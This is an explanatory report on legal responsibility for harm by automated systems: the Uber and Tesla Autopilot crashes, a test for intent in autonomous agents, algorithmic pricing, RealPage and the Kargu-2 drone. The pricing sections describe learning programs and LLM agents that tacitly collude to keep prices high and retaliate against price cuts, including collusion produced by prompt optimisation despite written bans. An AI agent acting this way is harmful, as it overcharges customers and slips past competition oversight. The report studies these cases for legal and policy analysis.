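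Herzberg's death probably required both kinds of cause. If the classifier had labelled her a pedestrian throughout, the system would probably have had several seconds to slow down. Even under Uber's rules, it could sometimes use a pedestrian's observed speed and direction to predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk, as long as the label stayed the same.

Suppose the classifier had been just as bad but Volvo's emergency braking had been on. Volvo simulated this with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The SUV missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the SUV was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the maximum speed at which Volvo's pedestrian detection could work. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy at the correct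 speed, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

Uber also ran a simulation, using software from September 2018. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weaker evidence about the rules, because Uber had by then both changed them and improved the classifier, so it is unclear from the simulation which change would have saved her. The result does show that the problems were fixable. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had stopped discarding histories, allowed for jaywalkers, removed the delay, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

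On its own, the one-second delay was probably the least important of the written rules. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures puts the SUV about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Because the software limited how quickly braking could build up, braking at once would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. The software would not have braked hard anyway, because it could no longer prevent the collision. Discarding the history did more harm, because for more than four seconds it helped hide that something was moving steadily towards the SUV's lane.

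### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. While the SUV was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet for reporting problems, but its records showed no activity at that time. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB thought was probably enough.

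The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing cause. Two people rode in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when Uber removed one, partly to run more cars. Cameras filmed the remaining person, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever looked at Vasquez's. Uber already knew that phones were a problem, because in the eleven months to February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. It had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and found that drugs had possibly impaired Herzberg's judgement.

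A collision with a jaywalker was clearly foreseeable, even though the exact series of labels would have surprised anybody. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks, and its training course taught operators to expect this, but the software made no proper allowance for these people. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the sequence of events "was predictable except for the exact time and place".

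The NTSB does not decide who is liable, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, so no jury divided the fault between the company and its employee. In March 2019 a county prosecutor in Arizona announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

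### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this kind of outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. This happens because control has moved to the machine and its many designers, while the public and the courts still look for somebody at the controls. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where much of the blame fell on operators or pilots who had to interpret confusing information from automated equipment.

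Much about the Tempe crash fits this account. Uber's engineers treated Vasquez as the main safeguard in an emergency, but the software gave her no signal when it began its one-second wait. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to act on. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, which was Vasquez's job, and that they get worse as the system gets more reliable. She had already driven the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode.

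But Elish's argument is about people who have little control, and Vasquez had a good deal. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal, three weeks of training and a clear view of Herzberg for more than five seconds. Uber's rules prohibited phones. A pilot who misreads contradictory instruments is trying to do the job, which is hard to say of someone with a television programme playing. Vasquez also did not take all of the blame, since the NTSB criticised Uber at length. Elish's idea explains why attention goes to the person in the seat, but a court cannot use it to decide how much blame that person deserves. In Tempe, it seems reasonable to say that Vasquez was at fault for the phone and Uber was at fault for making one unsupervised person its main protection against a known weakness, although only Vasquez was convicted.

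### Benavides v. Tesla

Autopilot does less than Uber's system was meant to do. It steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

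Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design and failure to warn. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make them pay attention. Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the car's control of its speed. Tesla had also blamed the driver in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, that driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. In the Florida case, the people hurt were bystanders. The judge, Beth Bloom, ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective, and let the main claims go to trial.

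The Model S sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes, but Tesla said during the lawsuit that it could not find it. After an expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's own computer, Tesla located its copy. The plaintiffs called this concealment, while Tesla said that it had made a mistake. The plaintiffs might never have seen the record if the car's computer had not survived. An investigator would need such a record to separate written from learned causes. If the car never detected the Tahoe, the fault probably lay in what its software had learned. If it detected the Tahoe and did nothing, somebody may have written a rule that prevented it from reacting.

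In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. It put the harm to the plaintiffs at $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, to punish the company rather than compensate the plaintiffs. A news report gives the total as $242,570,000. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Parameter's *Tesla TSLA stock federal judge upholds $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

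Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and objected to evidence about the missing data, Elon Musk's public statements about Autopilot, and other crashes that Tesla considered too different to be relevant. It also argued that the damages were far too high. It said that compensatory damages should be at most $69 million and that punitive damages could not exceed Tesla's share of that, so Tesla would have owed about $46 million. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, finding no new argument that justified a different result, and Tesla said that it would appeal.

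In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that very large awards discourage useful innovation, and that the trial court should have applied a limit in Florida law. Limiting the damages to that multiple would leave Tesla owing about $170 million, but would not change the finding that it was one-third responsible. A bill in the Florida Senate would have gone further by restricting the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems, but it stalled in committee in March 2026.

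Other juries may not get to divide the blame. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla settled a Californian case over a 2023 crash in which a Model S with Autopilot on hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim based on Musk's statements to proceed. In June 2026, Tesla had settled another case, over the death of a pedestrian. The terms of the Californian settlement are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fault Tesla in effect accepted.

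### Why the outcomes differed

The two results come from different kinds of proceeding, so they do not show that Uber was judged less to blame than Tesla. To convict someone of negligent homicide in Arizona, a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt a gross departure from reasonable care, which is more than the ordinary carelessness that supports a civil claim. This is easier to prove against one person with a phone than against a company whose bad decisions were spread among engineers, managers and supervisors. A civil jury only has to find the plaintiffs' case more likely than not. It can also assign each party a percentage of the fault, whereas a criminal court has to convict or acquit each defendant separately.

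Uber also avoided a civil trial by settling. If Herzberg's family had gone to trial, Uber might have done worse than Tesla. Vasquez's position as a trained employee made her easier to prosecute, but because she was Uber's employee, the company could also have had to pay for her share of the fault under vicarious liability, as well as its own. McGee was Tesla's customer, so Tesla was responsible only for its own 33 per cent.

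What each driver had been told also mattered. Uber had told Vasquez to keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake. Tesla had given McGee warnings, which it called extensive, but it had also sold him a product named Autopilot, and its chief executive had publicly praised the product's abilities. The Florida jury heard the chief executive's statements and could blame Tesla for encouraging the same inattention for which Tesla blamed McGee. Prosecutors in Arizona had no similar evidence that Uber encouraged Vasquez to look away, although they could have argued that Uber's lack of supervision had the same effect.

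Neither result depended on whether the fatal behaviour was written or learned. The NTSB had set out Uber's written decisions in unusual detail by the time the grand jury charged Vasquez, but nobody charged the company. The Florida jury could find Tesla responsible for letting an inattentive driver rely on Autopilot on that road without deciding why Autopilot failed to stop for the Tahoe. The distinction between written and learned behaviour would matter more if someone claimed that a car had been working towards a collision.

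### Testing whether a car's choices aimed at a collision

Driving into somebody on purpose is a much more serious crime than doing it by accident. A trained system has no list of goals that an investigator could read, so Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a test for intent that examines the system's choices. They think it plausible that a system's maker should face a stricter standard if the system harms intentionally than if it harms through negligence or accident.

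The test needs a model of the scene that gives the probability of each next situation after each possible action. It also needs the system's policy, meaning the complete pattern of which action it takes in which situation. At a given moment, the investigator calculates three chances of a collision: the chance under the system's actual policy (P), the lowest chance that any permitted policy could have achieved (Pmin), and the highest (Pmax). The "intention quotient" is then:

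(P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

A result of 0 means the system did as much as possible to avoid the collision, and 1 means it did as much as possible to cause it. The denominator, Pmax − Pmin, is the "scope of agency", which measures how much the system's choices could affect the outcome. If it is close to zero, the quotient is poor evidence, because the collision was almost equally likely whatever the system did.

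Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian. Careful driving would reduce the chance of a collision to 10 per cent, the worst driving would raise it to 90, and the car's own policy makes it 70. The quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75, and the scope of agency is 0.8. A moment later the car is so close that the lowest possible chance is 85 per cent, the highest is 95 and the car's own is 94. The quotient is now 0.9, but the scope of agency is only 0.1. The method averages the quotients, weighted by scope of agency, which gives about 0.77. The average scope of agency is 0.45.

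Cano Córdoba and colleagues chose thresholds for their experiment. They counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, provided that the average scope of agency was at least 0.5. By these thresholds, the car in the example has a high enough quotient but too little agency, so the result is inconclusive. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, suggests adjusting the thresholds to the standard of proof, so that a criminal case would require stronger evidence than a civil one.

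When a crash gives too little evidence, the investigator changes the scene slightly and calculates again. The experiment simulated a car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. The recorded crash gave a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of agency of only 0.18. The researchers then varied how slippery the road was, how cautiously the pedestrian behaved and whether the truck was there. After 20 variations, the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope of agency reached 0.5, which was enough to conclude that the car showed evidence of intention. The conclusion was correct, because the researchers had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian whenever it could.

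They also tested two other drivers in the same scene. A cautious one scored 0.14, clear evidence against intention. A reckless one, which ignored the pedestrian completely, settled at about 0.53, and the method was still inconclusive after 100 scenes. The reckless car was indifferent to the pedestrian rather than half intending to hit anyone, but the quotient does not measure indifference separately. This is a serious gap for legal purposes, because car companies are accused of recklessness and negligence far more often than of wanting to kill.

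The Tempe crash shows another difficulty. From 5.6 seconds before the impact, the car could almost certainly have either avoided or hit Herzberg, depending on its policy. Uber's system carried on at about 44 mph, so its quotient would probably have been high for most of that time, even though the system never registered that a person was crossing. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not capture what a system believes, so they claim only to find evidence of intention. Changing the scene should help here. If the investigator put Herzberg on a crosswalk, with a steady label, Uber's system would presumably slow down, whereas a car trying to hit pedestrians would not.

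The test also requires resources that most investigators lack. The simulated car never went faster than 5 metres per second, and its world had about 120,000 possible situations, far fewer than a real street. If the policy is a neural network, someone first has to translate the relevant part into a form the calculation can use. The choice of permitted policies also affects the result. The researchers excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because a car that never moves will never hit anyone and would make every normal driver look worse by comparison. In a lawsuit, the two sides would argue about that choice, and the manufacturer would hold both the policy and most of the data needed to check it.

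## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

In both car crashes, people had written some of the rules that mattered. Economists have produced a clearer case of harmful conduct that nobody programmed, though only in simulation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program pursued only its own seller's profit, and neither could message the other. They still settled on prices well above the competitive level and answered price cuts by cutting their own prices. It would be illegal for human sellers to form a cartel by agreeing to do this.

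### Two sellers and a table of 3,375 numbers

The two sellers offer similar but not identical products, which cost 1 each to supply. In every period, both simultaneously choose a price from a list of 15. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a critical re-examination of the experiment, puts the competitive price at about 1.47. Both sellers would charge this if each maximised its profit for that period alone, given the other's price. A monopolist that owned both businesses would charge about 1.93.

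Each program uses Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table of estimates of how much profit each price will eventually bring in each situation. The situation is simply the pair of prices from the period before, so there are 225 situations with 15 possible prices in each, or 3,375 estimates. After every period the program changes one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

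The learning rate, α, determines how far new experience shifts the old estimate, and δ determines how much future profit counts. In the main experiment α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last time, and the program's highest estimate in that situation is 6.00, for charging 1.78 again. Both sellers do so, and each earns about 0.32. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.00), or 6.003. If this continues, the estimate will rise slowly towards 6.4.

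The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks at random to improve its estimates for the other prices. At first every choice is random. In the main experiment, about two-thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 periods, and about 2 per cent after a million. The program does little more than this, and its code contains nothing about retaliation or the other seller's profit.

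Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and normally stopped a session once neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. Across the learning and exploration settings they tried, the programs captured between 70 and 90 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. In the main experiment they captured 85 per cent, so each seller earned about 44 per cent more than it would have under competition.

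| Version of the experiment | Share of the possible extra profit |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, main settings | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| A seller enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |
| Programs care much less about the future (δ = 0.35) | 16% |
| Trained programs meet new opponents | About 20% at first |

The 16 per cent is close to nothing, since the coarse list of prices alone could account for about 12 per cent. Programs with no memory of past prices also priced almost competitively. These results suggest that prices stayed high only when each program could react to what the other had done and gave weight to the consequences.

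To observe the reaction to a price cut directly, the researchers forced one trained program to lower its price for a single period. Under the model's demand formula, a seller charging 1.78 could raise its profit for that period by about a tenth by dropping to around 1.6. But in the next period the other program dropped its price to about 1.54 on average, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and on average it cost the seller that made it 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit. After a small cut, both programs charged less than the cut price before raising their prices again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this further drop makes sense as punishment and would not happen if the programs were merely drifting back to their earlier prices.

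### Strategy or poor learning?

With settings in the middle of the range, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Den Boer and colleagues add that a program should be judged by the profit it is meant to maximise. This objection is hard to answer for the original program because, with δ at 0.95, profit 100 periods away counts for less than 1 per cent of profit today. A seller with the same objective would gain almost nothing from success after 850,000 periods.

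Training the programs before release would help only partly, because the trained programs had adapted to each other. When Calvano and colleagues paired them with new opponents, most of the extra profit vanished. It returned in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to the old level. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned collusive pricing much sooner in some runs of the same simulated market.

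The other main objection is that the programs may have failed to learn how to compete. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. When the programs gave no weight to future profit, only the second kind priced competitively. Retaliation can't explain the first kind's high prices, because those programs ignored the future. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, likewise attribute such high prices to too little exploration, and suggest that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder.

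Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accept that this "spurious" collusion exists and attribute it to one way of exploring. If a program's profit estimates all start far too high, it tries each price until poor results lower the estimate, and may then settle on a bad choice. They simulated sales of identical products that cost sellers 1 and for which buyers would pay up to 2. Programs without memory kept prices well above cost when they explored this way, but their prices fell to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, when they explored at random. Programs that explored at random, remembered the last prices and gave weight to future profit earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profit, and punished price cuts.

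That is a good reply to the claim that poor exploration explains everything, but it doesn't answer all of the criticism. Den Boer and colleagues show that non-collusive strategies can produce the same dip and recovery after a forced cut. Calvano and colleagues also concede that their programs punish price rises as well as cuts, and call this puzzling. The experiments therefore show that retaliation can arise without anyone programming it, but not that a real company would get it from this program.

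The dispute matters less for responsibility than for economics, because either way customers overpay and nobody specified the high price. If the cause is poor exploration, though, a developer chose an identifiable setting and could have tested it, which looks more like ordinary carelessness.

### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarcer, partly because companies rarely disclose what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which by law report their prices to a public database. Software that learns to set those prices became widely available in 2017. Two of the researchers describe the method in a shorter article of the same name (Clark and Ershov, 2023).

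Nobody had a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers inferred which ones did. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017. Stations that buy such software may differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers estimated its effect from how widely each station's brand had adopted it, reasoning that headquarters often push or subsidise new technology.

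Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent overall, but not at stations without local competitors. This counts against the idea that margins rose simply because the software was better at reading demand. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, by almost 40 per cent compared with places where none did. Stations in those places became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

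This resembles what happened in the simulations, and it is the best evidence that the problem exists outside them. But the researchers saw only prices, so they could not tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same pricing program, or whether somebody had written the rapid matching into it. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

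### Language models as price-setters

A language model already has information about price wars from its training when it starts setting prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), agents built on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. In the main version, according to the consultancy Keystone, two agents competed for 300 periods. Each agent was given its own profit and the prices from the last 100 periods, and could write notes to itself about its plans and insights. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which reuses the design, reports that the agents quickly reached high prices without communicating and without any mention of coordination in their instructions. Their notes expressed concern about price wars. Seemingly innocuous changes to the prompt's wording affected how high prices went.

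Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, found a similar effect in a small experiment on what simulated firms produce. With a neutral prompt, the firms' specialisms diverged and stabilised within two rounds. With a prompt that emphasised efficiency, the models stopped competing altogether. A manager could write "efficiency" in a system prompt without intending to stop competition. Forbidding collusion in the prompt may not prevent it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites an experiment in which a written ban failed to reduce collusion, while an enforcement mechanism succeeded.

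The prompt may not have a human author. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), two agents share a prompt that starts with no extra instruction. An automatic process repeatedly runs them through several markets and revises the prompt based on the results, until the agents reliably keep prices high. An investigator would find a written instruction on file, as in the refund example with the mistyped amount, but no manager would have written it. The investigator would need to question whoever chose the goal of the revisions and approved the final text.

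Even the prompt and the model together don't determine the outcome. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, which normally forces prices down towards cost. Agents that saw the raw history of both sellers' prices and named one price per period could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents received summaries of their own past profits and, every 25 periods, set the probabilities the system used to draw their prices. Against copies of themselves, these agents moved towards competitive prices.

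When agents with different set-ups faced each other, one sometimes kept its price very high while the other learned to sell just below it. The first then occasionally dropped its price to win back some customers, and both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing the prompt and the model is not enough. The deployer usually makes the choices that mattered here, such as what history the agent sees and how often it acts, and may make them to save money on model queries. A developer could fairly say that the same model competes properly in another set-up.

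### Why the law looks for an agreement

Competition law generally prohibits companies from agreeing to keep prices high, but not from charging high prices. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices". If two sellers watch each other and each decides that a price cut would be unprofitable, they have usually done nothing illegal, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. Economists call this tacit collusion.

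Judges have practical reasons for this rule. High prices can have many causes, and courts can hardly order a company to ignore what its rivals charge. People also found tacit collusion difficult, especially with more than two sellers, so tolerating it did little harm. Calvano and colleagues think learning programs may weaken the case for tolerating it, since theirs "leave no trace whatever of concerted action". Clark and Ershov reach the same legal conclusion about real companies, that a seller adopting pricing software on its own initiative would not break the law in most countries.

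The Singapore judges in Quoine v B2C2 looked at what the programmer knew, but doing the same here would not establish an agreement. A programmer at one company might know that such programs often end up with high prices and still have agreed nothing with anybody. Agents that exchange messages could come closer to an agreement, but the sellers in these experiments only saw prices.

Some economists would therefore prohibit certain pricing rules instead, such as rules that punish a rival's price cut. Clark and Ershov think this is feasible because an algorithm's rules, unlike a human cartel's, are "directly specified in the code". That is true of written rules, but the code of the Q-learning programs specifies only how to learn, and the punishment is in the table of estimates. An investigator could still read the program's response to each of the 225 pairs of prices from that table. A language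 model has no such table, so an investigator would have to test its behaviour. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, also raised the possibility that, if evidence of harm grew, companies that had broken competition law might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed.

### RealPage and the new state laws

The best-known American case over pricing software did not depend on showing that an algorithm had learned to keep prices high on its own. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging in a passage quoted by Common Dreams that competing landlords "agree to share" confidential data on rents and leases to train and run the software. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists further allegations, including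 features designed to limit rent cuts and meetings where rival managers exchanged sensitive information. If these allegations are true, people set up the data sharing between competitors, signed contracts to take part and wrote some of the software's rules. The algorithm might still have learned its recommendations from data, but prosecutors did not need to explain how.

RealPage settled with the department in November 2025. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press, but it accepted a monitor for three years and agreed to help the government's case against landlords. According to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents and stop training its models on data from active leases. These limits restrict the data that shapes a model's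 behaviour, so nobody has to establish what the model learned. They would not affect the programs in the experiments, which used only prices that any rival could see. A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing.

Renters recovered more from their lawsuit against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Other claims continue. Several states argue that the federal deal does not end their own case, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, and a judge in the District of Columbia has cancelled the March 2027 date for a jury trial there. The largest cases settled, so no court has used them to decide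 how much data sharing amounts to an agreement. A federal appeals court gave some indication in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), when it held that Las Vegas hotels' separate licences for the same pricing software did not in themselves restrain competition.

Two states have since passed laws aimed at shared software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. New York's 2025 law covers only housing but does more to relax the need for an agreement. It treats landlords as colluding if they knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of software that gathers and analyses several owners' data. Neither law clearly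 covers two sellers who each train their own program. California's might cover rivals who use the same language model to react to each other's prices, but a claimant would still have to prove conspiracy or coercion.

### Telling a designed scheme from a learned one

If two petrol stations on the same road both earn higher margins after installing pricing software, a driver who suspects collusion can see little besides the prices. The stations hold the logs and their correspondence, and the software companies probably hold the code and the training records. Calvano and colleagues recommend that authorities demand the programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market.

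An investigator would first look for evidence of human design, such as a line of code that matches every price cut, a feed of a rival's confidential data, or a sales brochure that promises an end to price wars. An instruction to protect the whole market's profit would also be strong evidence, because a seller acting alone has no obvious reason to care about its rival's income.

If none of these turned up, the investigator could retrain the program from scratch several times with the same settings. A written rule would appear in every copy from the first day. In the experiments, learned strategies developed gradually, and the final prices and pattern of punishment varied between sessions. The investigator could also pair the program with an unfamiliar opponent. Learned coordination should mostly collapse at first, as it did when Calvano and colleagues swapped the partners, while a rule that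 matches every price cut would work against any opponent.

A forced price cut may reveal retaliation, but that doesn't show whether a program is following a written rule or a learned strategy, since both can retaliate. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) finds that some learning programs keep prices high without punishing anybody, so the test can also miss the problem.

The hardest case would be one in which a company trained fifty versions of a pricing program and installed the one that earned the most. Someone at the company would have selected the high prices without writing them into the program, perhaps after seeing in a simulation how it responded to a rival's discount. Records of the other 49 versions would show what the company had to choose from, but the company would have little reason to keep them.

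## The Kargu-2 drone in Libya and responsibility in war

After an attack in a war, investigators seldom get the weapon's software or any help from the people who launched it, whereas a competition authority can demand a pricing program and test it. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country, described drones that could attack without contact with an operator. Journalists soon asked whether a robot had killed people without a human choosing them. The Panel had not claimed that this had happened, and nothing it published could settle the question.

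### What the Panel wrote

On 27 March 2020 Libya's UN-backed government announced an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. Turkey supplied the government with weapons including the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The Turkish state-owned company STM makes it. The Panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged". It attributed these attacks to combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", which it grouped with loitering munitions, weapons that circle over an area until they strike. It described the autonomous systems as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

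The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit any particular convoy, and "remotely engaged" could equally describe an attack by a drone that a person was flying by video. The sentence about programming has no footnote, and it describes how somebody had set the drones up, not what happened on any flight. The Panel gives no date, place or number of victims for a Kargu-2 attack. The Panel's table of embargo breaches dates the drone's identification in Libya to 27 May, two months after the offensive began.

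The Panel did mention "significant casualties", but the phrase refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. An article in The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the Red Cross's website, took it to mean Haftar's soldiers. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the Panel did not say for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone.

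STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drones attacked autonomously and, according to the EurAsian Times, stressed the role of "a manual operator pressing a button". TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes a Turkish official as saying that the Turkish armed forces have an unambiguous procedure for the final order. Neither statement settles whether the drones attacked autonomously. An operator might press a button to approve a particular truck, or to send a drone to search for one. The official was speaking about Turkish forces, and the Panel did not specify whether Turks or Libyans launched the drones. STM had advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against vehicles and people, and KPBS (2021) reports that the Kargu-2 can operate both manually and autonomously. So the drone could probably do what the Panel described, but that does not show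 that anybody used it that way.

### How a munition finds its target

A person who flies a munition remotely watches its video and chooses what to hit. If it hits the wrong truck, the cause is probably a human mistake, a poor picture or a lost signal.

Soldiers can instead send a munition to an area with a fixed rule for what to attack. Israel developed the Harpy to do this in the 1980s. It can circle for up to nine hours, searching for air-defence radar signals, and dives at any radar it detects. Nobody picks the particular radar, but the engineers can say in advance what will trigger an attack, much as Boonen could explain his program's price of 10 bitcoin. The Panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons sent to the government side. A weapon that the Panel would call autonomous therefore need not use machine learning.

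A munition with learned image recognition compares its camera images with patterns learned from training pictures. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst quoted in the Verge article, points out that a child in the street will not be carrying a powerful radar, but an image classifier might mistake the child for a soldier. People still write some of the rules, such as the area to search and the confidence score the classifier must reach before the munition attacks.

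Suppose a classifier recognises 90 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian ones for military. On a busy road with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, it will pick out 18 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones, so more than a third of its targets will be civilian. On a supply route with 20 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, it will pick out the same 18 and probably make no mistakes. Whoever chooses the road therefore determines most of the risk to civilians, even though nobody can predict which civilian vehicles the classifier will pick out.

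### Why wreckage and video rarely settle it

Wreckage can identify a type of weapon, and the Panel claims more than 80 per cent confidence for another item in its table based on images of wreckage. But wreckage may not show whether a Kargu-2 was used autonomously or manually, because the camera and motors are the same in both modes and the explosion may destroy whatever memory recorded the setting. Video from the ground shows a drone diving at a truck, but Kallenborn says that one used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, adds that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it is hard even to connect a given death with a drone.

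Radio recordings would help more. A steady video link until impact would suggest, but not prove, that a person was flying the drone. The absence of a signal would be ambiguous too, because an operator may have locked the drone onto a truck before the link failed. The best evidence would be the control station's logs, the mission file and the software version. The unit that launched the drone would hold the logs and STM would probably hold the software, but neither had an obvious reason to give them to the Panel.

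### Who could answer in law

Even if the drones chose their own targets, the attacks may have been lawful. Retreating soldiers remain legitimate targets unless they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The harder case is a drone that hits somebody the law protects, such as a civilian driver.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in a war, even when they disobey orders, and a claimant generally does not have to prove that any individual intended the breach. Libya would be responsible for its government's troops, and Turkey for its own personnel or for an operation it controlled. But victims have few courts where they can sue a state over a battle. The Panel's finding against Turkey was that it broke the embargo by transferring the Kargu-2, which does not depend on how the drone found its targets.

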